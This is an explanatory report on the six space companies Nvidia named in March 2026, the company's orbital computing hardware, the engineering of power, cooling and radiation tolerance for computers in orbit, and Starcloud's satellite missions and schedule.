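# The six space companies Nvidia named in March 2026 and their computing missions

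## What Nvidia announced in March 2026

On 16 March 2026 Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train and run AI models, named six companies that use its hardware for space missions: Aetherflux (Cowboy Space since May 2026), Axiom Space, Kepler Communications, Planet Labs, Sophia Space and Starcloud. It announced them at GTC, its developer conference in San Jose, where it also presented the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, a new computing module for satellites. Nvidia gave no release date for the module and named only one of the six companies, Aetherflux, in connection with it.

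The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which suit AI because they carry out many simple calculations at once. Training sets a model's parameters from data, which can take weeks on thousands of GPUs for a large model. Inference runs the trained model on new input, for example to find clouds in a photograph, and may need only one small chip. Nvidia markets its orbital hardware almost entirely for inference.

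### Two uses for a processor in orbit

A satellite in low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 km above the ground, can send data down only while a receiver is in view, and only as fast as its radio or laser allows. Engineers call this transmission the downlink. Satellite cameras and radars collect more data than operators can practically send through it, according to Nvidia's *Space Computing*, a product page from mid-2026. Onboard processing addresses this by having a computer on the satellite analyse the data and send down only the results. Nvidia says this cuts the delay from hours to minutes, but cites no measurement.

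Φsat-2, an experimental European Space Agency satellite, already identifies cloud-covered images on board, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026). The agency also gives users the input data, because developers can learn from reworking it. Onboard processing therefore does not always remove the need to send or store the fuller data, and the bandwidth it saves depends on how much of the original data users will later want.

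An orbital data centre is a larger system of one or more satellites that carry data-centre-class processors and sell or use their computing power, which may be for work unrelated to space. Sunlight attracts investors because it is almost uninterrupted in some orbits and costs nothing once the solar panels are up. Bisnow's *Nvidia Launches Line Of Processors For AI Data Centers In Space* traces the large technology firms' interest to the months before GTC. Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025, with plans for two prototype satellites carrying its own AI chips by early 2027, and Blue Origin and SpaceX disclosed their own plans within weeks. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch a million satellites for AI computing, Dataconomy reported, crediting CNBC. Scientists opposed the plan because of light pollution and orbital debris.

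Onboard processing works on data that is already in orbit, so any reduction in its volume before the downlink saves on transmission. A job from a customer on Earth has to be sent up and its result sent back down, so an orbital data centre has to do the job for less than one on the ground, including the cost of transmission both ways. A data-centre satellite could also combine the two uses by processing raw images from nearby observation satellites for their owners, whose data is already in space.

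Nvidia does not always distinguish orbital data centres from onboard processing. Its mid-2026 page defines orbital data centres as satellites with GPU-class hardware that process AI work in space "instead of sending raw data to Earth", which describes onboard processing. The distinction matters for the six companies because some are building data centres and others are adding a small computer to a satellite that has another job.

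### The hardware in the March release

In its press release Nvidia (2026) presented three products for orbit and one for the ground. Three of the four were already on sale.

Jetson Orin is the smallest, a low-power module that handles images, navigation and sensor data on the spacecraft. Nvidia sells the same module for use on Earth. Satellite builders often buy it inside another company's computer, and Nvidia lists several such computers on its current space page. Aitech's S-A2300 is designed for low Earth orbit. EDGX's Sterna, which Nvidia calls flight-proven, is used in very small satellites, including some on five-year missions.

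IGX Thor is a larger industrial module for real-time AI. Nvidia stresses its safety functions and secure boot, which checks at start-up that the software is genuine. The company expects the module to let spacecraft process sensor data and act on it without waiting for ground control.

The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition is a data-centre GPU for use on Earth. It processes archives of satellite images, which Nvidia says run to hundreds of petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Ground stations have traditionally done this work in batches on ordinary processors, and Nvidia claims the GPU is up to 100 times faster than such systems. Much of the satellite industry's computing is done on the ground and will continue to be.

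The Space-1 Vera Rubin Module is the new product, and the only one Nvidia offered specifically for orbital data centres. It is named after the Vera central processor and the Rubin GPU, Nvidia's newest generation. Nvidia intends it to run large language models in orbit and to process data from space instruments as it arrives. The company said the module would be available "at a later date".

Nvidia says the Rubin GPU on its Space-1 module delivers "up to 25x more AI compute" than an H100 for inference in space. The H100 is a data-centre GPU from 2022, two generations older than Rubin, and Starcloud had put one in orbit in 2025. Nvidia's headline figure compares only the two GPUs on inference, so it does not cover training, the whole module, or how Space-1 compares with a Rubin system on the ground.

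Nvidia did not publish how it calculated the 25-fold figure. SiliconANGLE (2026) gave the Rubin GPU's speed as 50 petaflops, or 50 million billion calculations a second, in NVFP4, a coarse 4-bit number format that Nvidia designed for AI. Dividing by 25 gives 2 petaflops, which is about the peak speed of an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. The H100 has no 4-bit mode. If Nvidia arrived at the figure this way, part of the gain comes from using coarser numbers, and the ratio would be the same on the ground as in orbit.

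Those conditions determine how much of a chip's peak speed a satellite can use. A satellite has a fixed supply of electricity and can lose heat only by radiating it away, so the useful measure is inference per watt. Readers can't calculate this for Space-1 from the release because Nvidia left out the power draw. Nvidia also left out the mass, the price and any radiation test results, although energetic particles in space can flip bits in a chip and damage it over time. SiliconANGLE noted on the day of the announcement that the number of processors was missing too. A GTC slide that StorageReview later reproduced showed a module with four GPUs. Dataconomy quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that "we have to figure out how to cool these systems out in space" and that many good engineers were working on it.

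### What the release ties to each company

The release names all six companies in one sentence and then quotes five chief executives. Nvidia connects particular companies with particular products only in those quotations.

| Company and its business | Nvidia product named | What the chief executive said it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Aetherflux: solar power and computing in orbit | Space-1 Vera Rubin Module | Solar-powered AI in orbit, autonomous operations |
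| Axiom Space: commercial space stations | None | No quotation |
| Kepler Communications: a data network of satellites | Jetson Orin | Managing and routing data across the network |
| Planet Labs: daily images of the Earth | CorrDiff (AI models, not hardware) | Getting from raw pixels to usable information in near real time |
| Sophia Space: hosted computers in orbit | Jetson Orin | AI capability inside small, passively cooled computers |
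| Starcloud: orbital data centres | None | Training and inference for customers in space |

Nvidia said the six companies "are using NVIDIA accelerated computing platforms" for space missions "across orbital and ground environments". That description is broad enough to include a company that has a Jetson Orin on a satellite, or one that processes downlinked images on a rack of GPUs in an office, even if it has not ordered Space-1.

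Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Vera Rubin Space Module* (2026), an article about Space-1, nevertheless reported that six space companies were understood to have "already deployed the platform". Its subheading is "No release date yet". The two statements cannot both be true of Space-1. Tom's Hardware most likely applied the general sentence about platforms, in the plural, to the one product in its headline.

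Aetherflux's case needs the most care because its founder, Baiju Bhatt, did name Space-1. He used the present tense, "delivers", to describe the module months or years before anyone could buy one, so his statement is evidence of an intention. Axiom's row is blank, but the company may use a lot of Nvidia hardware or hardly any, and the release would look the same. Starcloud's row understates what was known at the time, because the company had already flown its H100.

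The release contains no prices, order quantities, delivery dates or investments. It is unclear from the release whether any of the six had committed money to Space-1 or received hardware or engineering help from Nvidia. According to its closing legal text, many of the products "remain in various stages" and Nvidia will offer them on a "when-and-if-available basis". This language is standard in Nvidia's releases, but it also fits the Space-1 module, which has no availability date.

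### From Space-1 to Kyber Galaxy

By the middle of 2026, Nvidia's list of partners had grown. Its undated *Space Computing* page uses the name Cowboy Space, which Aetherflux took in May, and still presents Space-1 as the product for orbital data centres. Nvidia names Axiom Space, Cowboy Space, Kepler, Sophia Space and Starcloud from the March group as partners for these data centres, and adds Firefly Aerospace, Muon Space and Vast. It lists Planet Labs separately, in an entry on processing images aboard satellites.

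Like the March release, the page could lead readers to assume that every listed partner has chosen Space-1, because the list directly follows Nvidia's statement that it enables orbital data centres through Space-1. In March, two of those partners, Kepler and Sophia, had mentioned only Jetson Orin. The list shows that Nvidia regards these eight companies as part of its space business, but not which hardware each has chosen.

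On 24 August Nvidia (2026) announced that SpaceXAI, the AI business of the rocket company SpaceX, would use Nvidia's new chips on the ground and later in orbit. SpaceX is much bigger than any of the six companies named in March. Most of the release is about data centres on Earth for Grok, SpaceXAI's language model. The rest describes a plan for the first generation of Starmind, a satellite for AI computing, to carry an adapted version of the Vera Rubin NVL72. StorageReview called this the "more speculative half" of the announcement, and Nvidia gave no launch date.

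The NVL72 is much larger than a module with four GPUs. It is a full data-centre rack that combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 Vera processors, joined by fast connections so that software can treat them as one machine. The ground version was in full production in 2026. A satellite carrying one would have to power and cool the entire rack by itself.

On 1 December, at a second GTC conference in Washington, Nvidia named the adapted rack Kyber Galaxy. In its release, Nvidia says it designed the system jointly with SpaceX and that the two companies will turn it into a reference architecture, a published pattern that other space firms can build on. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin NVL72 Space Computing Platform in Partnership With SpaceX*, a reprint of the release, Kyber Galaxy keeps the ground system's 72 GPUs and 36 central processors but takes up a third of the space. Nvidia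 promises tolerance of radiation, recovery from single-event upsets (errors that occur when one particle changes a bit) and materials that give off little gas in a vacuum. Liquid carries heat from the chips to fold-out radiators.

Much of the saving in size comes from removing cables. In the ground rack, a vertical spine connects the computing units with the switches that pass data between them. Kyber Galaxy instead has a midplane, a board in the middle that 18 computing blades and nine switch blades plug directly into, according to GeekRadar's summary of Nvidia's technical notes. That works out to four GPUs and two central processors on each computing blade.

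The same notes include a projection of up to 3.6 exaflops per satellite in NVFP4. This is exactly 72 times the 50 petaflops of a single Rubin GPU, so the projection assumes every chip runs at its full rated speed. A satellite that cannot shed heat fast enough would have to slow its chips, and Nvidia has published no figure for sustained performance. GeekRadar suggests judging a first flight, at least for Earth observation, by how soon after the satellite takes a picture people on the ground have an answer they can use.

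Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's data-centre computing business, told reporters that the system weighs about half a tonne, roughly as much as the payload of a typical commercial satellite. TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* could not establish whether that includes the radiators, solar arrays and spacecraft. It probably does not, because Nvidia says on its current product page that it supplies the computing system while partners supply the spacecraft, solar arrays, cooling, communications and launch. GeekRadar also reads the one-third figures as targets for the computing package alone. Nvidia has not disclosed Kyber Galaxy's power draw, so outsiders can only guess how large the radiators must be.

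| Product | Intended place | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin | On the satellite, for its own data | On sale |
| IGX Thor | On the satellite, for larger real-time tasks | On sale |
| RTX PRO 6000 | On the ground, for image archives | On sale |
| Space-1 Vera Rubin Module | Orbital data centres | No release date announced in March; absent from the current product page |
| Kyber Galaxy | Orbital data centres, first on SpaceX's Starmind | First launch planned for 2027 |

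GeekRadar and TechSpot report that Nvidia hopes to launch the first Kyber Galaxy in 2027. TechSpot adds that the press release has no firm delivery date and repeats the "when-and-if-available" caveat from March.

Space-1's future is unclear. The December release does not mention it, and Kyber Galaxy has replaced it on the product page. Kyber Galaxy is listed there as coming in two performance classes, NVL72 and a much smaller NVL4. Space-1 may have been renamed, since a four-GPU class would match the module on the March slide, but Nvidia neither confirms this nor announces a cancellation on the page. Whether Space-1 was renamed or cancelled could matter a good deal to Cowboy Space, whose founder mentioned it by name in March.

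SpaceX is the only customer for Kyber Galaxy that Nvidia has named, TechSpot reported on 2 December. Another announcement from that week, Casterline's (2026) *NVIDIA GeoNeMo Helps Developers Build Agents to Speed Geospatial Intelligence*, lists Planet Labs, one of the six, among several organisations that are exploring GeoNeMo, a free set of Nvidia software tools for analysing satellite data. The tools run on the ground as well as in orbit, and Planet can use them without a Kyber Galaxy. Nvidia says the reference architecture is meant for companies like the other five, so they may yet build on it, but this statement is not evidence that any of them has decided to.

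## How a computer is powered, cooled and protected in orbit

Sunlight arrives in Earth orbit at about 1,361 watts per square metre. A satellite's solar panels turn perhaps a fifth of it into electricity. The chips turn nearly all of that electricity into heat, which the radiators give off as infrared radiation. If the radiators give off heat more slowly than the chips produce it, the temperature rises until the chips slow down or fail.

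### Power and the choice of orbit

A satellite in an ordinary low orbit spends part of each orbit in the Earth's shadow. At an altitude of 550 km, an orbit takes 95 minutes, with up to 36 minutes in darkness, according to Turyshev (2026) in *Orbital Data Centers*, a feasibility study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A 1 MW computer that kept working through the dark would draw nearly 600 kWh from its batteries each time. Turyshev's formula gives a battery mass of 5 to 12 tonnes, assuming cells that store 200 watt-hours per kilogram and lose a fifth of their capacity with age. The lower figure requires discharging the batteries by 80% on each orbit, more than 5,000 times a year, which would wear them out quickly. The solar panels would also have to be about two-thirds larger to charge the batteries as well as run the chips.

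A satellite in a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit is in sunlight almost all the time because the plane of its orbit stays roughly lined up with the boundary between day and night. The Earth bulges at the equator, and the pull of the bulge slowly turns the plane of a near-polar orbit. At the right combination of altitude and tilt, the plane turns once a year, so it keeps roughly the same angle to the Sun. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Google's Project Suncatcher, proposes such an orbit and states that a panel in near-continuous sunshine can receive up to eight times as much solar energy in a year as one at mid-latitudes on the ground.

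Because the Earth's axis is tilted, a satellite in this orbit at 600 km passes through the Earth's shadow on each lap for about three months around one of the solstices. Turyshev's eclipse formula gives some 20 minutes of darkness per lap at the worst point. The operator has to choose between carrying batteries that are little used for the other nine months and slowing the chips for up to a fifth of each lap. Some designers overlook these eclipses. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026), a proposal for a 16 MW satellite, describes the orbit as free of eclipses all year.

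### Getting rid of the heat

SatNews' *The “Physics Wall”* (2026) explains that cooling a computer in space is difficult, even though space is cold, because a vacuum is a near-perfect insulator, as in a thermos flask. On the ground, fans and water pipes carry heat from a server to the air outside. A satellite has no air around it, so it can shed heat continuously only through infrared radiation. The cold sky helps only by sending almost no heat back.

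The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the amount of heat a surface radiates:

P = εσAT⁴

P is the radiated power in watts, A is the area of the surface in square metres, and T is its temperature in kelvin, measured from absolute zero. The emissivity ε, between 0 and 1, is the power the surface radiates as a fraction of what a perfect radiator of the same area would emit at the same temperature. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power.

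One side of a panel at 300 K (27°C) with an emissivity of 0.9 therefore gives off about 413 watts per square metre. The table below applies this to four sizes of computer. The 8 kW and 200 kW rows match Starcloud's satellite designs, and the 1 MW row matches the rocket stage that Cowboy Space wants to use as a data centre. The solar panels are 22% efficient, as Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assumed for SpaceX's Starlink satellites, and produce about 300 watts per square metre.

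| Load | Radiator at 300 K, one side | Radiator at 350 K, one side | Solar panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kW | 2.4 m² | 1.3 m² | 3.3 m² |
| 8 kW | 19 m² | 10 m² | 27 m² |
| 200 kW | 484 m² | 261 m² | 668 m² |
| 1 MW | 2,420 m² | 1,310 m² | 3,340 m² |

At 1 MW and 300 K (27°C), the radiator would cover about nine tennis courts and the solar panels nearly thirteen. The radiator is smaller than the solar panels at every size because a square metre of radiator at that temperature gives off more heat than a square metre of solar cells supplies as electricity. A radiator with dark sky on both sides needs only half the area. Sunlight that the solar panels don't convert to electricity heats them, but they shed that heat from their own surfaces.

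The heat a radiator gives off rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so warming it from 300 K to 350 K (77°C) cuts the area it needs by almost half.

Sunlight has the opposite effect, because a radiator that faces the Sun squarely and absorbs a fifth of the light takes in 272 watts per square metre. At 300 K it would then shed a net 141 watts per square metre, so it would have to be almost three times as large to shed the same heat. Designers therefore turn radiators edge-on to the Sun or shade them with the solar panels, which is easier in a dawn-dusk orbit because the Sun stays on one side. Heat from the Earth is harder to avoid, since the Earth fills much of the view from a low orbit, reflects sunlight and gives off infrared.

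Turyshev includes these effects in a worked case for 1 MW of computing. He adds 25% to the load for pumps, power conversion and other equipment, reduces the radiator's output by 15% for obstructed views, and subtracts 150 watts per square metre for heat absorbed from the surroundings. At 350 K, he calculates a radiator area of 2,500 square metres, nearly twice the table's figure for that temperature. With the same allowances, a radiator at 300 K would need about 6,200 square metres. The case also requires 5,640 square metres of solar panels, after allowing for ageing and electrical losses. A working satellite would need considerably more radiator and solar panel area than the minimums in the table.

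Weight may matter more than area, because the operator pays to launch it. Radiators of the International Space Station's era shed about 13 watts per kilogram, according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, a study by the research group Forethought. At that rate, shedding 1 MW of heat would take 77 tonnes of radiator. Forethought estimates that carbon-fibre panels with special coatings could reach 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, or 3 to 6 tonnes for the same load, and concludes that cooling is more manageable than people commonly assume. Nobody has yet deployed radiators that good at the scale of a data centre. Turyshev's case comes to 100 watts per kilogram, which is closer to Forethought's projection than to the space station figure.

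### From the chip to the radiator

An H100's heat has to spread over a much larger surface before it can be radiated away, because the chip gives off up to 700 watts from about eight square centimetres of silicon, some 2,000 times as much per unit of area as a radiator at 300 K. The main design choice is how to move the heat to that surface. An article on SpaceX's plans in SpaceWar, an online news service, is much more pessimistic, arguing that a square metre of packed GPUs produces vastly more heat than a square metre of radiator can shed. The comparison is correct, but it doesn't show that the chips can't be cooled.

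Passive cooling lets heat conduct through metal or graphite, often with the help of heat pipes. A heat pipe is a sealed tube of fluid that evaporates at the hot end and condenses at the cold end, carrying heat without a pump. Tens of thousands of spacecraft have used them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues prefer passive parts because they are more reliable. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* describes a design with chips between the solar cells and the radiator across thousands of panels, so the heat from each chip travels only a short distance. Sophia Space is also building passively cooled panels. These layouts put the chips farther apart, which is a drawback when many of them have to work on one model.

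A pumped liquid loop, like the one in Kyber Galaxy, suits chips packed closely together. Cold plates attached to the chips transfer their heat to the liquid. To remove 1 MW of heat with water that warms by 10°C, the pumps must move about 24 kilograms a second. Keeping the chips closer to the radiator's temperature requires a faster flow, and pumping power rises faster than the flow. Pumps can also fail, and a speck of debris can puncture a loop. The chance of avoiding a puncture falls exponentially with the radiator's area and its time in orbit, so designers divide large radiators into sections that valves can isolate, which adds weight.

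*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) describes a small version, in which each 2 kW unit has its own water loop and a radiator of about 2 by 3 metres. The electronics stay at about 80°C, and the water also serves as a radiation shield. The design puts the radiator's mass at only 5 kg, or 0.8 kg per square metre. That looks optimistic next to Turyshev's range of 2 to 10 kg per square metre, which includes the supporting structure and puncture protection.

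With either method the chip is hotter than the radiator, because heat flows only from hot to cold and the temperature drops a few degrees at every joint along the way. A chip cooled by a radiator at 350 K therefore runs above 77°C. Hotter chips leak more current, have less timing margin and wear out sooner, according to *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), so using a small, hot radiator to save weight may shorten the chip's life.

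### What radiation does to a chip

Protons held by the Earth's magnetic field, particles from the Sun and cosmic rays from further away all pass through satellites in low orbit. Some of the damage they do to chips is gradual, as charge builds up in the insulating layers until the transistors no longer switch properly. Engineers measure the accumulated radiation dose in rads or krad (thousands of rads).

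A single particle can also cause damage. In a single-event upset, the mildest kind, the particle flips a bit, and writing the correct value back repairs it. If the particle disturbs control circuitry instead, the device may hang until it restarts, which is called a functional interrupt. The most dangerous event is a latch-up, in which the strike opens a path for current between the power supply and ground inside the chip. The current can burn out the chip unless a protective circuit cuts the power in time.

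Shielding mainly reduces the accumulated radiation dose. Turyshev expects a computer behind a few millimetres of aluminium to receive about 5 krad over five years in a dawn-dusk orbit at 600 km, and 12 to 20 krad at 1,200 km. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect only 0.75 krad over the same period in their orbit, probably in large part because they assume 10 mm of aluminium. A shield that thick weighs 27 kg per square metre, and the most energetic protons and cosmic rays still pass through it.

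Manufacturers can also harden a chip's design against radiation. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules this out for affordable AI computing, because hardened chips are expensive, slower than standard chips and several manufacturing generations behind them. Starlink satellites use some hardened parts, so a builder could harden the electronics that keep the satellite running and accept more errors in the AI chips.

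Commercial chips in orbit depend on systems that catch errors and recover from them. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each piece of data, enough to repair a single flipped bit and usually to detect two. A watchdog circuit restarts a computer that stops responding. Long jobs save their progress at intervals, so a crash erases only the work done since the last save. Redundant chips can repeat a calculation and compare answers, but each repetition uses power and produces heat.

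If a particle disturbs a calculation, error-correcting memory stores the wrong result, because it only corrects errors that arise after data is stored. Errors that no mechanism reports are known as silent data corruption. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports a simulation of faults in the circuits of a production-class GPU, which took more than three million simulator hours. Single-bit flips made up only a minority of the flips in the corrupted results, and some results turned into zeros, infinities or invalid numbers. Software that tests for implausible values could catch some of these errors but would miss wrong numbers that look plausible.

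### Radiation tests of AI chips

In the first published radiation test of a data-centre AI accelerator, Google's Suncatcher team (Agüera y Arcas and colleagues) put a Trillium TPU, Google's own AI chip, and its host server in a 67 MeV proton beam at the University of California, Davis. The chip's high-bandwidth memory began to show irregularities at 2 krad. Everything else kept working up to 15 krad, the highest dose tested, which one chip received. They conclude that the TPU can survive a five-year mission, since 2 krad is almost three times the 0.75 krad they expect it to receive. But that margin depends on their thick shield. At Turyshev's figure of 5 krad over five years, the memory would reach 2 krad after about two years.

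The team also counted errors. The last column of this table converts their results to the dose they expect in orbit, 150 rads a year.

| Error | Dose per event | Rate in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption, per TPU | About 17 rad | 9 a year |
| Uncorrectable memory error, per TPU | 44 rad | 3 or 4 a year |
| Host crash from its main memory | 400 rad | One in 2.7 years |
| Host crash from its processor | 450 rad | One in 3 years |
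| System crash, per TPU | 5,000 rad | One in 33 years |

A TPU that handles one inference request a second and makes nine silent errors a year would return about one wrong result in three million, which the team considers likely to be acceptable. Errors are a bigger risk in training because each step builds on the one before. A thousand TPUs training one model would have about 24 silent errors a day, and the team says the effect on training needs further study.

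Proton tests reproduce only part of the hazard, because cosmic rays also include heavier nuclei, which deposit far more energy along their path and are more likely to cause latch-up. Roffe, Stansberry and colleagues (2025) tested an 8-watt AI chip with such nuclei for NASA and reported the results in *EdgeCortix SAKURA-II Machine-Learning Accelerator SEE Heavy Ion Test Report*. They saw no latch-up or permanent damage, even with xenon ions. Most failures were lost connections to the host computer that needed a restart. Most wrong outputs were corrected on the next image, probably because the chip reloaded its data from memory outside the beam. In orbit, that memory would be exposed to radiation too. In several cases, though, the chip kept misidentifying objects until the operators reset it.

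Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) recorded one such episode in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*. They ran an image classifier on a commercial programmable chip, using only ten test pictures, none of which showed a bird. After 61 correct answers in one run, the system answered "bird" 39 times in a row, until a scheduled reload ended the run. The software was still running at its normal speed, the system log contained no related entries, and the power readings were in range, so a watchdog would have missed the fault. The researchers recommend checking the classifier's answers, which an operator could do by regularly feeding in a picture whose correct label is known.

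There were also seven interruptions during the test. Two needed only a restart of the program, four needed a reboot or reset, and one needed a sequence that included switching the power off and on. The exposure was heavy, equal by the Suncatcher team's conversion to several decades of protons behind shielding in Google's orbit. The seven interruptions and the two episodes of wrong answers all occurred when a wider beam also covered the neighboring memory, which had no error correction. But the wider beam came later in the test, so the memory may not have been the cause.

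The published tests of Nvidia hardware cover the small modules. Oxford (2025), in *Radiation tolerant S-A2300 AI supercomputer completes LEO mission testing with successful results*, reports a gamma-ray test of Aitech's S-A2300, which contains an industrial version of the Jetson AGX Orin. All its functions passed at doses up to 10 krad, and Aitech's simulations suggest that the shielded computer could withstand 20 krad in orbit. An earlier study, *Single Event Effects and Total Ionizing Dose Radiation Testing of NVIDIA Jetson*, put the Orin AGX's limit at 19 krad. Both figures are well above a five-year dose at 600 km. However, Aitech's gamma-ray test measured only the effects of accumulated dose, not upsets or latch-up. None of these tests includes an H100 or a Rubin GPU, and the best public evidence on Nvidia's data-centre chips comes from Starcloud's flight.

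Radiation can make the parts around a processor fail before the processor does. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes a 2022 proton test of four commercial solid-state drives by the Aerospace Corporation, an American research organisation. The beam destroyed one drive. The two from Western Digital had a tenth as many interrupts as the others, and the better-suited model should hang about once every two years at an altitude of 500 km. Testing is an inexpensive way to choose parts that withstand radiation, but a builder has to repeat the tests whenever a supplier changes a component.

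### What nobody can repair

Operators on the ground can restart a satellite's computer, reload its software and route work around a faulty chip, but they can't replace a burned-out chip, refill a coolant loop or renew worn solar cells. On Earth, technicians swap failed TPUs by hand. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider this impractical in space and propose launching spare chips instead. If a tenth of the chips failed each year, an operator who wanted 100 working ones after five years would have to launch about 170. Some loss may be tolerable without spares, because Turyshev expects the solar panels to lose about 15% of their output, which would leave an ageing satellite unable to power all its original chips.

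Robots might one day swap modules, but *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* warns that making a satellite maintainable also makes it harder to cool. A joint that can be taken apart generally conducts heat less well than a permanent one.

Google and Turyshev both plan for satellites to last five years. Turyshev estimates that over that time, losing 10% of a fleet's satellites each year raises the cost of each unit of computing it delivers by 27%, and losing 20% raises it by 58%. Working chips also become outdated, as the H100 already has. When Turyshev combines the 10% failure rate with a 20% annual improvement in chips on the ground, the cost increase reaches 93%, because satellites keep the processors they launched with.

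## Starcloud: data-centre chips on satellites

Starcloud is the only company known to have run an H100 in orbit, according to Payload's *Starcloud Announces $250M Series A Extension*. Philip Johnston, Ezra Feilden and Adi Oltean founded the company in 2024, originally as Lumen Orbit, and it is based in Redmond, Washington. By early December 2026 it had launched one 60 kg satellite and had asked the US government for permission to operate 88,000 satellites.

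### Starcloud-1

Starcloud-1 went into orbit on 2 November 2025, according to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*. The satellite, about the size of a small fridge, travelled on a SpaceX rideshare, a launch on which many small satellites share one rocket. In its funding announcement of 30 March, Starcloud (2026) says it designed, built and launched the satellite in 21 months with $3 million of early investment.

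Before the launch, Nvidia's *How Starcloud Is Bringing Data Centers to Outer Space* said the satellite would offer 100 times more GPU computing than any earlier space mission. Neither Nvidia nor Starcloud explains the comparison. Nvidia rates its fastest Jetson Orin module at 275 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the H100, counted the same way, at about 4,000 trillion, or about 14 times as many. The hundredfold figure must be based on a chip slower than that Orin module or on a different measure.

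Starcloud-1's power supply limited what it could test. Starcloud-2 will generate about 8 kW, around 100 times more than Starcloud-1, according to SpaceNews' *Starcloud achieves unicorn status with $170 million raise for orbital data centers*. That puts Starcloud-1 at about 80 watts. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or 350 in its low-power version, so Starcloud-1 could run one at full power on stored battery charge for only 7 to 14 minutes an hour, and less after powering its radio and other equipment. If the ratio is even roughly right, Starcloud tested the chip in bursts and left it idle most of the time. The satellite therefore never had to shed 700 watts of heat continuously, and radiation had fewer chances to cause computing errors.

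### What Starcloud ran on the H100

In December 2025 Starcloud trained one language model in orbit and ran another made by Google, according to the company's page on the satellite. The trained model was NanoGPT, a small program that OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy wrote for teaching. The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation* reported that the training text was the complete works of Shakespeare.

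Starcloud's 2026 funding announcements do not give the model's size or the length of the training run. Karpathy's own small Shakespeare example has about 10 million parameters and takes around three minutes to train on an A100, the H100's predecessor. A run like that would fit easily into one burst of power. Radiation would also be very unlikely to cause an error during it, since Google's beam tests implied about nine silent errors a year in each Google chip. The run showed that the H100 and its software worked after launch, but it did not test training a large model.

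Sources disagree about whether the Google model is Gemini or Gemma. Starcloud called it "a version of Gemini" in its March announcement, and several news outlets repeated this. Gemini is Google's main family of models, and Google does not release the files needed to run it independently. Gemma is a separate family of smaller models, based on the same research, that anyone can download.

The model was Gemma, which Nvidia had said before the launch was the one Starcloud planned to run. Starcloud calls it "a version of Gemini" on its website, but the same page reproduces a message from Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, congratulating the team on using "our highly efficient open source Gemma models". Starcloud presumably chose the better-known name because the two model families are related.

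The third job was commercial. By March 2026 Starcloud was processing data from the radar satellites of Capella Space, another American company, The Next Web reported. Radar suits onboard processing because it produces so much data, about 10 gigabytes a second by Johnston's estimate. Neither the March nor the August funding announcement mentions the Capella work, so there are no figures for its speed or accuracy. If the data reached Starcloud-1 through a ground station, the job tested the processing but did not reduce the amount of data Capella's satellites had to send to the ground.

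The Next Web reported that one of the satellite's GPUs, an Nvidia A6000 workstation card that flew alongside the H100, failed during the launch. Starcloud did not mention this in its March announcement, which lists four "industry firsts". The failure is little evidence of how radiation affects GPUs, but it matters for the business because nobody can replace a card that breaks during launch.

Independent sources document the launch, but almost all the evidence for the computing results comes from Starcloud itself. Karpathy and Hassabis know the two models well, but they congratulated the company without describing any checks of their own. Johnston told TechCrunch that Nvidia had examined the flight data closely before investing, which is also the company's account. Starcloud's two funding announcements give no operating hours, chip temperatures or error counts. Those figures would show how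 the H100 compares with the chips that researchers have tested in particle beams.

### The launch that was not in November 2026

Starcloud-1 launched in November 2025. More than four months later, at least one summary of Nvidia's March 2026 announcement listed a Starcloud launch in November as still to come. That date comes from Nvidia's earlier article about the company, which described the launch as "planned for November" without giving the year.

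Starcloud did plan another launch for late 2026, that of Starcloud-2, but the target was October. The schedule has moved several times:

- In mid-2025 Starcloud said on its website that the satellite would be fully operational "by 2026".
- In February 2026 Johnston wrote on LinkedIn that it would launch in October, as reported in CRN's *AWS Is Going To Space With Data Center Startup Starcloud Via Outposts*.
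- By mid-March the website gave 2027, according to ISS Tracker's *Starcloud files plans for 88,000-satellite constellation*, a reprint of a SpaceNews article.
- Two weeks later, in the funding announcement, the company again promised a launch "later this year".
- In August Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, reported that Starcloud had booked two Starcloud-2 satellites, of 8 kW each, on rideshare flights in 2027. Other reports that month put the first in January.

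A SpaceX rideshare did fly around the original date, but Starcloud-2 had moved to 2027 by then. The rideshare carried 130 payloads, including Cowboy Space's first satellite, according to Boyle (2026), in *SpaceX’s rideshare launch kicks off milestone mission for Starfish Space’s first Otter*. No Starcloud-2 launch or further schedule change had been reported by early December 2026.

The delay is short for the space industry. But it means that everything Starcloud has shown in orbit still comes from one small satellite, while its plans and valuation have grown a great deal.

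### What Starcloud-2 will carry

Each Starcloud-2 satellite weighs about 450 kg and has 8 kW of power. On the ground, a single standard Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kW. The satellite is still a big step from Starcloud-1 because it should be able to keep its processors running most of the time.

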